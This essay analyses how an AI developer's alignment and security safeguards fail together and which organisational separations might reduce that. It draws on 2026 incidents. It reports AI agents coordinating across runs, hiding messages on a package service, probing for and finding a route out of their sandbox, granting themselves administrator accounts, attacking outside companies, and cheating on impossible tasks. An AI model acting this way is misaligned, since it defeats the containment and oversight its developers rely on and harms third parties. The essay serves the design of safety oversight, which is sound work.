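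Suppose that 1% of odd episodes at a developer come from agents working together to get around their limits, and that harmless bugs cause the rest. The training team finds agents leaving notes in files, which is ten times as likely if the agents are working together as if a bug is the cause. The security team finds unusual requests from the same machines, which are also ten times as likely. From its own evidence, each team should put the chance that the agents are working together at about 9%. Someone who knows both facts should put it at about 50%, as long as the bugs that produce notes don't also tend to produce unusual requests. If the developer stops runs when the chance reaches 30%, teams that don't share their findings would let this run continue.

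The leaders who handled OpenAI's July 5 break-in had a similar problem, because they didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in late May. Their staff rebuilt the package service, which wiped the board only as a side effect.

OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. Someone who knew only about a server break-in could have concluded that the repair was working. If they had also known how the agents had behaved since May, they might have realized that the agents were still looking for a way out. The agents found one about 35 hours later. OpenAI reconstructed this timeline afterwards and doesn't say whether anyone noticed the failed attempts at the time.

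Better communication might not have been enough, because the team in late May and the responders on June 27 each already had evidence of both the agents' misconduct and the hole in the network. The blog post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* treats seeing such things without acting as worse than failing to notice them. The outside investigation can't show what became of the May warning, because the period it covers begins a month later. Greenblatt and his colleagues give that period as June 26 to July 13, which is longer than Fortune reported.

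### A central response to incidents

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. A specialist in only one field could easily misread such an incident, so OpenAI is centralizing its response and specifying which teams must take part.

Its new protocol will also list behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between runs. A team that sees what OpenAI's staff saw in May could then escalate it without first deciding whether it is a safety or a security problem.

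But a central response can make both safeguards fail together. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) explains that whatever manages a set of backups has to be about as reliable as the most critical task it supports. Duplicating the manager doesn't solve the problem, because something must then manage the duplicates. His example is a British airliner that crashed at Kegworth in 1989 after one of its two engines failed and the crew shut down the other.

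At OpenAI, the on-call staff's advice on June 27 let both the agents' misconduct and the hole in the network continue. If central responders misread an alert, other teams may not feel entitled to act on it. OpenAI is building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert, but that won't help if a responder misjudges it.

### Sagan's case against extra guards

After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the United States to add guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure. Extra guards might introduce errors that defeat every defence at once, shirk because they assume other guards are keeping watch, or encourage people to take greater risks. Separating an AI developer's teams can create the same problems, because it usually adds people, such as a second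 approver or a group that monitors both teams.

Sagan uses aircraft engines to explain the first danger. In a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he assumes that 40% of engine failures also disable every other engine, for example by starting a fire. If each engine fails with probability p, and a share c of failures disables all the engines, a plane with n engines loses all power with probability

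1 − (1 − cp)^n + ((1 − c)p)^n.

The last term is the chance that every engine fails separately, and the rest is the chance that at least one failure disables them all. If c is 40% and p is an exaggerated 10%, the chance of losing every engine is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. The third engine adds another possible fire but hardly any useful backup. Sagan says Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

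OpenAI's agents used the package service as a message board and a route to the internet. The service was partly a protection, because it let sandboxes install software without contacting public sites directly, yet it contributed to the failure of both safeguards. It may still have been safer than letting every sandbox contact those sites itself.

Guards can also be insider threats. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Sagan later wrote with Matthew Bunn, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. That share may be high because guards made up much of the staff with access. Still, a new team that monitors both safeguards may add insiders with permissions over both.

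People are more likely to shirk when several of them check the same thing. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, but apparently none noticed that some switches were upside down.

The training and security teams have different jobs, so a security engineer has little reason to expect the training team to close a network port. But dealing with a note that an agent leaves on a package server isn't clearly either team's job, so each may expect the other to do it.

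Sagan's third danger is greater risk-taking, and he applies it to the Challenger launch. The night before the launch, four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, dropped their support for a postponement after a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a second O-ring. The cold made both O-rings less resilient. Sagan argues that Vaughan's account of normalization of deviance doesn't explain why nobody demanded more time that night. The two explanations seem compatible, since people could have learned to trust the second O-ring from years of safe flights.

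An AI developer that trusts its sandbox may be more willing to run a model without the usual protections, and one that trusts its model may give it wider permissions. Separating the teams can make this worse if one team knows only that the other's safeguard passed its tests. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox that its agents escaped, but we can't tell whether confidence in the sandbox influenced the decision to run the hacking test without the usual protections.

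A fourth problem, according to Norman, is that dedicated employees will defeat a safeguard that stops them from doing their work. If a researcher has to wait three days for another team to approve her access to a dataset, she may keep a private copy that neither team knows about.

### How often would extra protection backfire?

In the model of shirking behind his warning, Sagan assumes that one guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much the results change if each additional guard instead lowers effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The table gives the chance of stopping an attack under each model, assuming that any one guard can stop it and that the guards fail independently.

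| Number of guards | Sagan's model | Bunn's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

The models' results differ sharply for six guards but barely for two, and in both models two guards do better than one. Two guards would do worse than one only if shirking cut each guard's effectiveness from 75% to below 50%. Similarly, if one careful team misses 1% of dangers, two teams would each have to miss more than 10% to do worse together than the careful team alone. This threshold would be lower if the teams tended to miss the same dangers.

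Bunn says there are no public data on how strong these effects are, and suggests measuring them in mock attacks. He also points out that a larger force can help against insiders. With more guards, a facility can require two people to be present for critical tasks, and one traitor among 20 defenders does less damage than one among five.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates a facility that keeps hiring guards. Shared errors made security worse, and shirking wasted effort and made those errors more damaging. Greater risk-taking didn't cause a backfire by itself, but it left the facility more vulnerable to a shared error.

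This result comes partly from Ghaffarzadegan's assumption that the facility's ability to supervise guards stays the same as their number grows, which lets more attackers slip in among them. An AI developer could avoid some of this problem by expanding its vetting along with its teams.

Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) conclude in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* that redundant components rarely fail independently but usually still make a system less likely to fail. Sagan's argument is therefore more useful as a warning about how to add protection than as a reason to merge the two teams.

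### OpenAI's reorganization of its safety work

In July 2026, OpenAI moved its safety work closer to research. Chen (2026) reported on July 11, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. OpenAI didn't connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until July 20, so the change was not a response to that discovery.

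A dispute followed over the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) says the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* says OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public.

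On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then. According to TNW, nobody disputes that senior staff in different teams are responsible for different risks, so part of the disagreement may be about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

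TNW also gives the case for closer integration. A central safety team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, and its members may be too far from the models to understand them well. A specialist who works beside the engineers can raise a problem while the design is still easy to change. An executive over both research and safety could also order a change to a model's training without negotiating with another department. But bringing research and safety together doesn't necessarily bring the training team closer to the security team, so it may do little about the kind of problem OpenAI had in July.

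An independent team can object to a release without permission from the people who want to ship the model. If one executive is responsible for both progress and safety, she can settle conflicts between the two privately, and nobody else may learn how serious they were. A separate head of safety would have to take the disagreement to someone above both executives. TNW points out that a named team also gives regulators and employees somebody to hold responsible afterwards.

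OpenAI could still hold back a model after the reported break-up, since it slowed work on its Astra model in August. TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who made that decision. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which assesses models and their safeguards, and a board committee that oversees safety and security. The advisory group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, so its influence depends on whether they listen.

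### Anthropic's goals across departments

Departments can also coordinate without sharing a boss. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says many of its goals need people to work together "across reporting lines", and that publishing the goals should help push them to do so. For example, the company plans to keep central records of AI development, which are meant to reveal both stolen models and manipulated training. All full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap, so a training researcher can see which security improvements the company still wants to make.

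Shared goals can help two teams cooperate, but they don't protect either team's work from a change in the company's priorities, because the same leaders set the goals and can trade one for another. In May 2026, Anthropic delayed experimental security projects by more than four months to focus on general hardening. In October, it added two areas to the hardening goal and retired its main alignment goal while it considered which goals would work best. The list then had no separate alignment goal with a target date, although the central records would also help to protect training.

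### Sharing warnings while keeping authority separate

In July, OpenAI's leaders lacked information about the agents. The company could have given them that information without letting them change training data. A developer can let its teams freely share warnings and technical knowledge while each team keeps its own permissions, budget and authority to stop work. If a launch uses up the training team's budget, the security team can still pay for its own reviews.

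The teams should also tell each other what their safeguards fail to stop. A training team that knows which holes remain in a sandbox is less likely to rely on it when deciding whether to allow a risky test.

Two teams with separate authority to stop a run will stop more harmless runs than one team would. Suppose each team stops 80% of dangerous runs and 5% of harmless ones, and they decide independently. If either can act alone, they stop 96% of dangerous runs and about 10% of harmless ones. If both must agree, they stop only 64% of dangerous runs but almost none of the harmless ones. Letting either team stop a run is safer, but, as Norman would predict, researchers who lose one in ten of their harmless runs may start looking for ways around the rule.

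Sharing information can also bring back some of the problems that separation was supposed to solve. If a warning goes to four teams, each may assume that another will handle it, so the developer has to name someone who must respond.

When one team shares its explanation of an incident, it can pass a mistaken assumption to the other. If OpenAI's responders on June 27 had passed on the alarm and explained that scanning is normal in a hacking test, a training researcher might have accepted that explanation without reading what the agents had written. She would have been more likely to notice a mistake if she had read the logs and transcripts and written down her own judgement before hearing anyone else's.

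In an emergency, there may be too little time for that. OpenAI's teams, for example, have 30 minutes to assess a severe alert. If the first person to speak has a convincing but mistaken explanation, the other teams may agree that the alert is false and let the run continue.

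## Which separations would lower the correlation at an AI developer?

An AI developer can't separate everything at once, so it has to choose where to start. It could separate administrator permissions, reporting lines, budgets and rewards, or methods and AI tools. It could also separate the people who build a safeguard from the people who check it, or the company from its outside reviewers.

### Permissions, builders and checkers

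The simplest rule is that no administrator account may change both what a model learns and what it can reach. The incident at OpenAI shows how much access an intruder can gain from one permission. In one run, agents used files left over from an earlier break-in to make themselves administrators of the package service again. They then took control of a group of servers in the company's cloud and obtained login tokens for the systems that store its passwords and manage access permissions. On July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

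Separating permissions is fairly easy, since a developer can list its accounts and see which ones can change both a model's training and its access controls. Anthropic writes on its Transparency Hub, a page about its safety practices, that it protects its models with two-party controls and checks each user's access. Training data would need the same protection. Separating permissions would not stop a deadline or a false belief from affecting both account holders.

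Separating builders from checkers mostly improves each safeguard individually. If a second engineer reviews the sandbox and a second researcher reviews the training tasks, both failure rates should fall, but a bad month at the developer can still affect both builders and both reviewers. The two teams could lower the correlation by checking each other's work. A security engineer would ask how a model might exploit a training task, and a training researcher would ask what a persistent model might try in the sandbox. This takes time from people who are hard to replace. A single team checking both safeguards would take less staff time, but its mistakes would affect both.

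### Managers, money and methods

If the team that trains the model's values and the team that runs its access controls report to different directors, no single director can approve a risky exception for both. But the chief executive still oversees both teams, and the teams may share less of what they know. OpenAI's leaders lacked information about the message board in July, and a second reporting line might have left them with even less.

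Separate budgets and rewards address pressure from the launch date more directly. A developer could set a minimum number of days for each check before it chooses the date, pay neither team a bonus for launching on time, and schedule the security review for a different month. It would release some models later and would still face competition from rivals.

Using different methods and tools can keep one blind spot from affecting both teams. OpenAI now recommends "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack, but it doesn't recommend making those controls independent of the model's alignment, which its report covers in a separate chapter. A developer could have its security team review code with another company's AI model, but that company might then see confidential work. Running an openly available model on the developer's own servers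 would avoid this, though it may find fewer faults.

Outside reviewers don't have to please the developer's managers, unless they depend on those managers for their next contract. They can examine both the model's trained values and its access controls, but they know only what the developer lets them see.

| Separation | Common cause it removes | Causes it leaves | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
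| Administrator permissions | One person, account or model that can change both safeguards | Assumptions, culture, pressure | Slower access | Clear mechanism, but no measured effect |
| Builders from checkers | People approving their own mistakes | Anything that affects all the staff | More experts | Good for single safeguards, weak for joint failure |
| Reporting lines | One manager's decision about both | The chief executive, shared information gaps | Slower decisions | Thin, mainly NASA's experience |
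| Budgets and rewards | One deadline that cuts both checks | Competition between companies | Later launches | Theory, arithmetic and staff complaints |
| Methods and AI tools | Some shared blind spots | Staff, pressure, dangers that are hard for everyone | Weaker or less private tools | Measured, but on other kinds of safeguard |
| Company from outside reviewers | Internal culture and loyalty | Limited access, shared contractors | Money, time and possible leaks | Mixed |

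### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer's two safeguards can fail together for four reasons. Shared staff cause joint failures in 0.2% of attempts, shared assumptions in 0.3% and shared pressure in 0.5%. Each safeguard also fails independently in 2% of attempts, so both fail by coincidence in 2% × 2% = 0.04%. The joint failure rate is about 1.04%.

Separating the staff completely would lower it to 0.84%. But separation can also make each team worse at its job, for example because neither understands the other's systems. If each safeguard's separate failure rate rises to r, the joint rate becomes

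0.3% + 0.5% + r².

The joint failure rate reaches the original 1.04% when r² is 0.24%, or r is about 4.9%. Each safeguard's separate failure rate would therefore have to more than double to cancel the reduction in joint failures.

That makes separation look safer than it is. Single failures also do harm, for example when someone steals the model's weights. Separation might also increase the pressure on everyone. If extra approvals took so much time that joint failures from shared pressure rose from 0.5% to 0.7%, the increase would cancel the whole gain, even if r stayed at 2%.

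Few separations remove a cause completely. Suppose separate staff and permissions prevent 80% of the joint failures that come from shared staff, different methods prevent 40% of those from shared assumptions, and separate budgets prevent 30% of those from shared pressure. The last figure is the lowest because separate budgets don't remove the pressure from a company's rivals. The table gives the reduction in the joint failure rate, in percentage points, for three guesses about how much each cause contributes.

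| Assumed failures from staff, assumptions and pressure | Separate staff and permissions | Different methods and tools | Separate budgets and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5% | **0.16** | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.6% | 0.08 | 0.12 | **0.18** |
| 0.1%, 0.6%, 0.3% | 0.08 | **0.24** | 0.09 |

Each of the three separations prevents the most failures under one of the guesses. In the first row, separating staff prevents the most. Pressure causes more than twice as many failures as shared staff, but it is harder to remove. Making all three separations would still leave a joint failure rate of 0.61%.

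The example also assumes that each joint failure has one cause. If a failure needs both a rushed launch and a false belief about the sandbox, removing either would prevent it. The two separations would then prevent some of the same failures, so adding the second would help less than the table suggests.

The 2026 incidents suggest assumptions and pressure more than shared staff as the source of the correlation, as nobody has reported an insider behind them. If a developer doesn't know its own figures, I would still start by separating permissions, because this takes few resources and also limits what an escaped model can do. Next I would protect time for both checks, then introduce different methods and tools. An outside reviewer with access to both teams could tell whether those changes had worked. I would give separate reporting lines a lower priority because there is little evidence for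 them and the loss of information could be serious. Separating builders from checkers is worth doing anyway because it helps each safeguard individually.

### Boards and internal channels

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of board members, can delay a model's release over safety concerns. It oversees both safeguards, so it is well placed to notice if they are weakening together. But OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the July attack, so the power to delay a release would not have stopped the attack. The board appoints the committee's members, who depend on the company's staff for most of their information.

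Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees can elect some of the company's directors and, over time, a majority. According to Anthropic, the board and the trust receive its Risk Reports every three to six months, and outsiders review the reports. The trustees have more power than an adviser because they can change the board, but electing directors would take too long to stop a dangerous test.

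Anthropic's staff have three main ways to report a safety concern: an emergency alert system, a general forum and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. These could cover both safeguards, but someone who has seen only half of a problem may not think it is worth reporting, and may have no policy violation to point to.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the first such partnership. Accenture's evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and can talk to staff directly. They will attack models to expose flaws, and test the models' alignment and safeguards. Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to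 check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which could include promises about access controls.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but would prefer pooled or government money in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic was also negotiating with METR, which would use its own funds. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with AI developers and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture earns money by helping companies use AI, so whether it meets the first condition depends on what other business it does with Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but critics question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

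OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on November 16. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader study of its monitors depends on further agreement.
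- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Most of this work concerns trained values. Apollo and METR may also learn how well the monitors work, but thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example. Such an analysis would have been more useful here, since an incident file can show what happened to both the trained values and the access controls.

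The evaluators also have less access than Altman's pledge suggested. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they may talk to. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, says he saw outside auditors still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week there.

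Who pays OpenAI's evaluators seems to vary. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, describes an OpenAI policy of giving outside assessors either money or discounted computing power, regardless of what they conclude. This removes the most direct incentive to favor the company, but a group that hopes for a second contract may still soften its report. Published rules on when a developer may dismiss an embedded evaluator are hard to find. It would help to give evaluators a fixed term that the company could not end early, and to have a separate body decide whether to renew it.

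### The White House accord and legal duties

On September 29, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Donald Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its text. Each company promises internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them. The controls must cover both model alignment during training and the risk that models "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."

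The accord therefore covers both safeguards, which is an advantage over an audit of training alone. But three of its four layers are inside the company, and one internal team may check everything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards, which could spread good practice but could also lead every developer to miss the same problems.

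A law can give the decision to somebody the developer can't dismiss. Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code covers both safety and security, and in many cases it calls for outside evaluators. The developer still hires them, but the EU's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. Illinois's audit law, SB 315, is another attempt to require outside checks. In any audit, it matters who chooses the auditor and whether the same auditor sees both the training and the security records.

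Courts can also force a company to hand over records, usually after something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegations have not been proven in court. If the case produces detailed records of those incidents, outsiders might be able to see how often both safeguards failed together.

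### A testing contractor shared by four developers

One outside company can be a common cause for several developers. Irregular, an Israeli startup, tests how well AI models can hack. In a survey published by Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, among the independent groups that gave it an extra layer of validation.

In summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had attacked real systems during tests Irregular ran. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company's spokesperson as calling all three "the exact same evaluation-environment issue." Irregular would not tell Martin whether other clients were affected. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven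 weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then confirmed a single issue behind all four companies' disclosures and said it had told the developers in late July. If it had, it presumably already knew about Google when it declined to answer Martin on August 7.

The attack on Hugging Face was not one of these incidents, because it began in OpenAI's own sandboxes. OpenAI's case with Irregular was a separate test, in which its model broke into a website that had the same name as a fictional target. The earliest of Anthropic's four cases was in January, although Constantin dates the incidents to May. The total is still unclear because, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), Irregular's own report on August 14 did not say how often its tests had ended in a real attack.

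Irregular's mistakes removed the containment and also gave the models some reason to doubt that the systems were real. The Indian Express's *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* adds that Irregular sometimes gives models an impossible task and scores the techniques they try. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every task has a solution, so that agents have less reason to cheat.

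Constantin argues that one faulty test environment is a supplier management problem, whereas four developers separately losing control would have been a capability problem. That is a good reason not to count the four companies as independent evidence. But it doesn't excuse the models, whose behaviour Anthropic's own researchers judged reckless.

Shared contractors will be hard to avoid for now. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that few outside organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Irregular had only about 35 to 45 employees, depending on the report. OpenAI and Anthropic were still working with it, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. Accenture will also evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI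 safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

A developer can limit the damage by checking a contractor's work itself. Before each test, one of its own engineers could try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. Anthropic's new rules require partners to verify their sandboxes before every evaluation, state which targets are in scope and monitor the network during the test. But if only the contractor verifies the sandbox, one misunderstanding could still make both the sandbox and the check fail.

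### Coding incidents by cause

A developer could first review its past incidents to learn which separation it needs. For each incident, two people would independently record whether the trained values failed, whether the access controls failed, and the cause, such as staff, assumptions or pressure. There may be many incidents to review. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

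An incident log can badly mislead anyone measuring correlation, because it usually omits attempts in which nothing failed. In the worked comparison, each safeguard fails in about 3% of attempts, or about 300 out of 10,000, counting both shared and separate causes. Both fail in the same attempt about 104 times, but if the failures were independent, this would happen only about 9 times.

But the log contains only the 496 attempts in which at least one safeguard failed. An analyst who treated those as all the attempts would expect independent safeguards to fail together 300 × 300 / 496, or about 181, times. The analyst would find only 104 joint failures and conclude that the safeguards tend not to fail together, even though the second fails in more than a third of the cases where the first has failed. The developer therefore also has to estimate the number of attempts in which neither safeguard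 failed, for instance by reading a random sample of ordinary runs.

According to The Blaze, Anthropic's first review of its security tests covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six in which a model attacked a real organization, or about one in 23,500. If the connection was open in every run, this rate estimates how often a model's trained values fail badly once containment has failed. The true rate is higher if the connection was open in only some of the runs.

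Even with so many runs, the estimate is rough. Four of the six incidents were attacks by the same model on the same company, so they count as one, which leaves three. With three incidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one incident in 16,000 runs to one in 228,000.

### Planting faults for both teams to find

A developer can get more data by deliberately planting matching faults in copies of its systems, without putting its real systems at risk. For example, a training task might reward agents for leaving messages in folder names, while a package service in a test network lets them write such names. The training team looks for the first fault and the security team for the second.

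Suppose the developer plants 200 such pairs and each team misses 40 faults. If the teams were independent, they would both miss their faults in about 8 pairs. If they both miss in 16, the second team has missed 40% of the faults whose partners the first team missed, compared with 20% of its faults overall. Independent teams would very rarely produce this result. With only 20 pairs and four misses by each team, independent teams would both miss in two or more pairs about one time in six, so the test would reveal little.

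The people who plant the faults can only test for dangers they have thought of. If they share the teams' assumptions, the test will miss the worst blind spots and the measured correlation will be too low. Some of the faults could come from outside reviewers or past incidents at other companies. The developer should also compare pairs of similar difficulty before blaming the organization for the correlation.

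Teams that expect a test may check more carefully than usual, and results from a quiet month are weak evidence of how well they check in the week before a launch. Planting some faults during busy periods, without warning the reviewers, would show whether both teams' checking gets worse at the same time.

### Tracking what both teams miss

Between such tests, a developer can keep a list of real faults that anyone finds later, including customers and outside researchers. For each fault, it would record whether the training team and the security team each had a chance to notice it, and whether each did. The list covers real dangers, but it takes time to build and leaves out faults that nobody ever finds.

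Signs of strain, such as overdue reviews, are more frequent than failures, so the developer could count each team's overdue reviews every week. If both counts rise in the same weeks, a shared deadline may be the reason. A correlation of 0.5 over 52 weeks would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.68, though the true interval is probably wider because bad weeks often follow one another. An overdue review also isn't a failure, and staff might close reviews early if their managers rewarded a short list.

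None of these methods can quickly prove that a separation reduced real joint failures. A developer would need about 36,000 comparable attempts before the change and as many afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 1.04% to 0.84% in the worked comparison, at the 5% significance level. AI agents could make that many simulated attacks, but the test would measure the safeguards as they stood that week, not how the people who maintain them behave over a year of launches.
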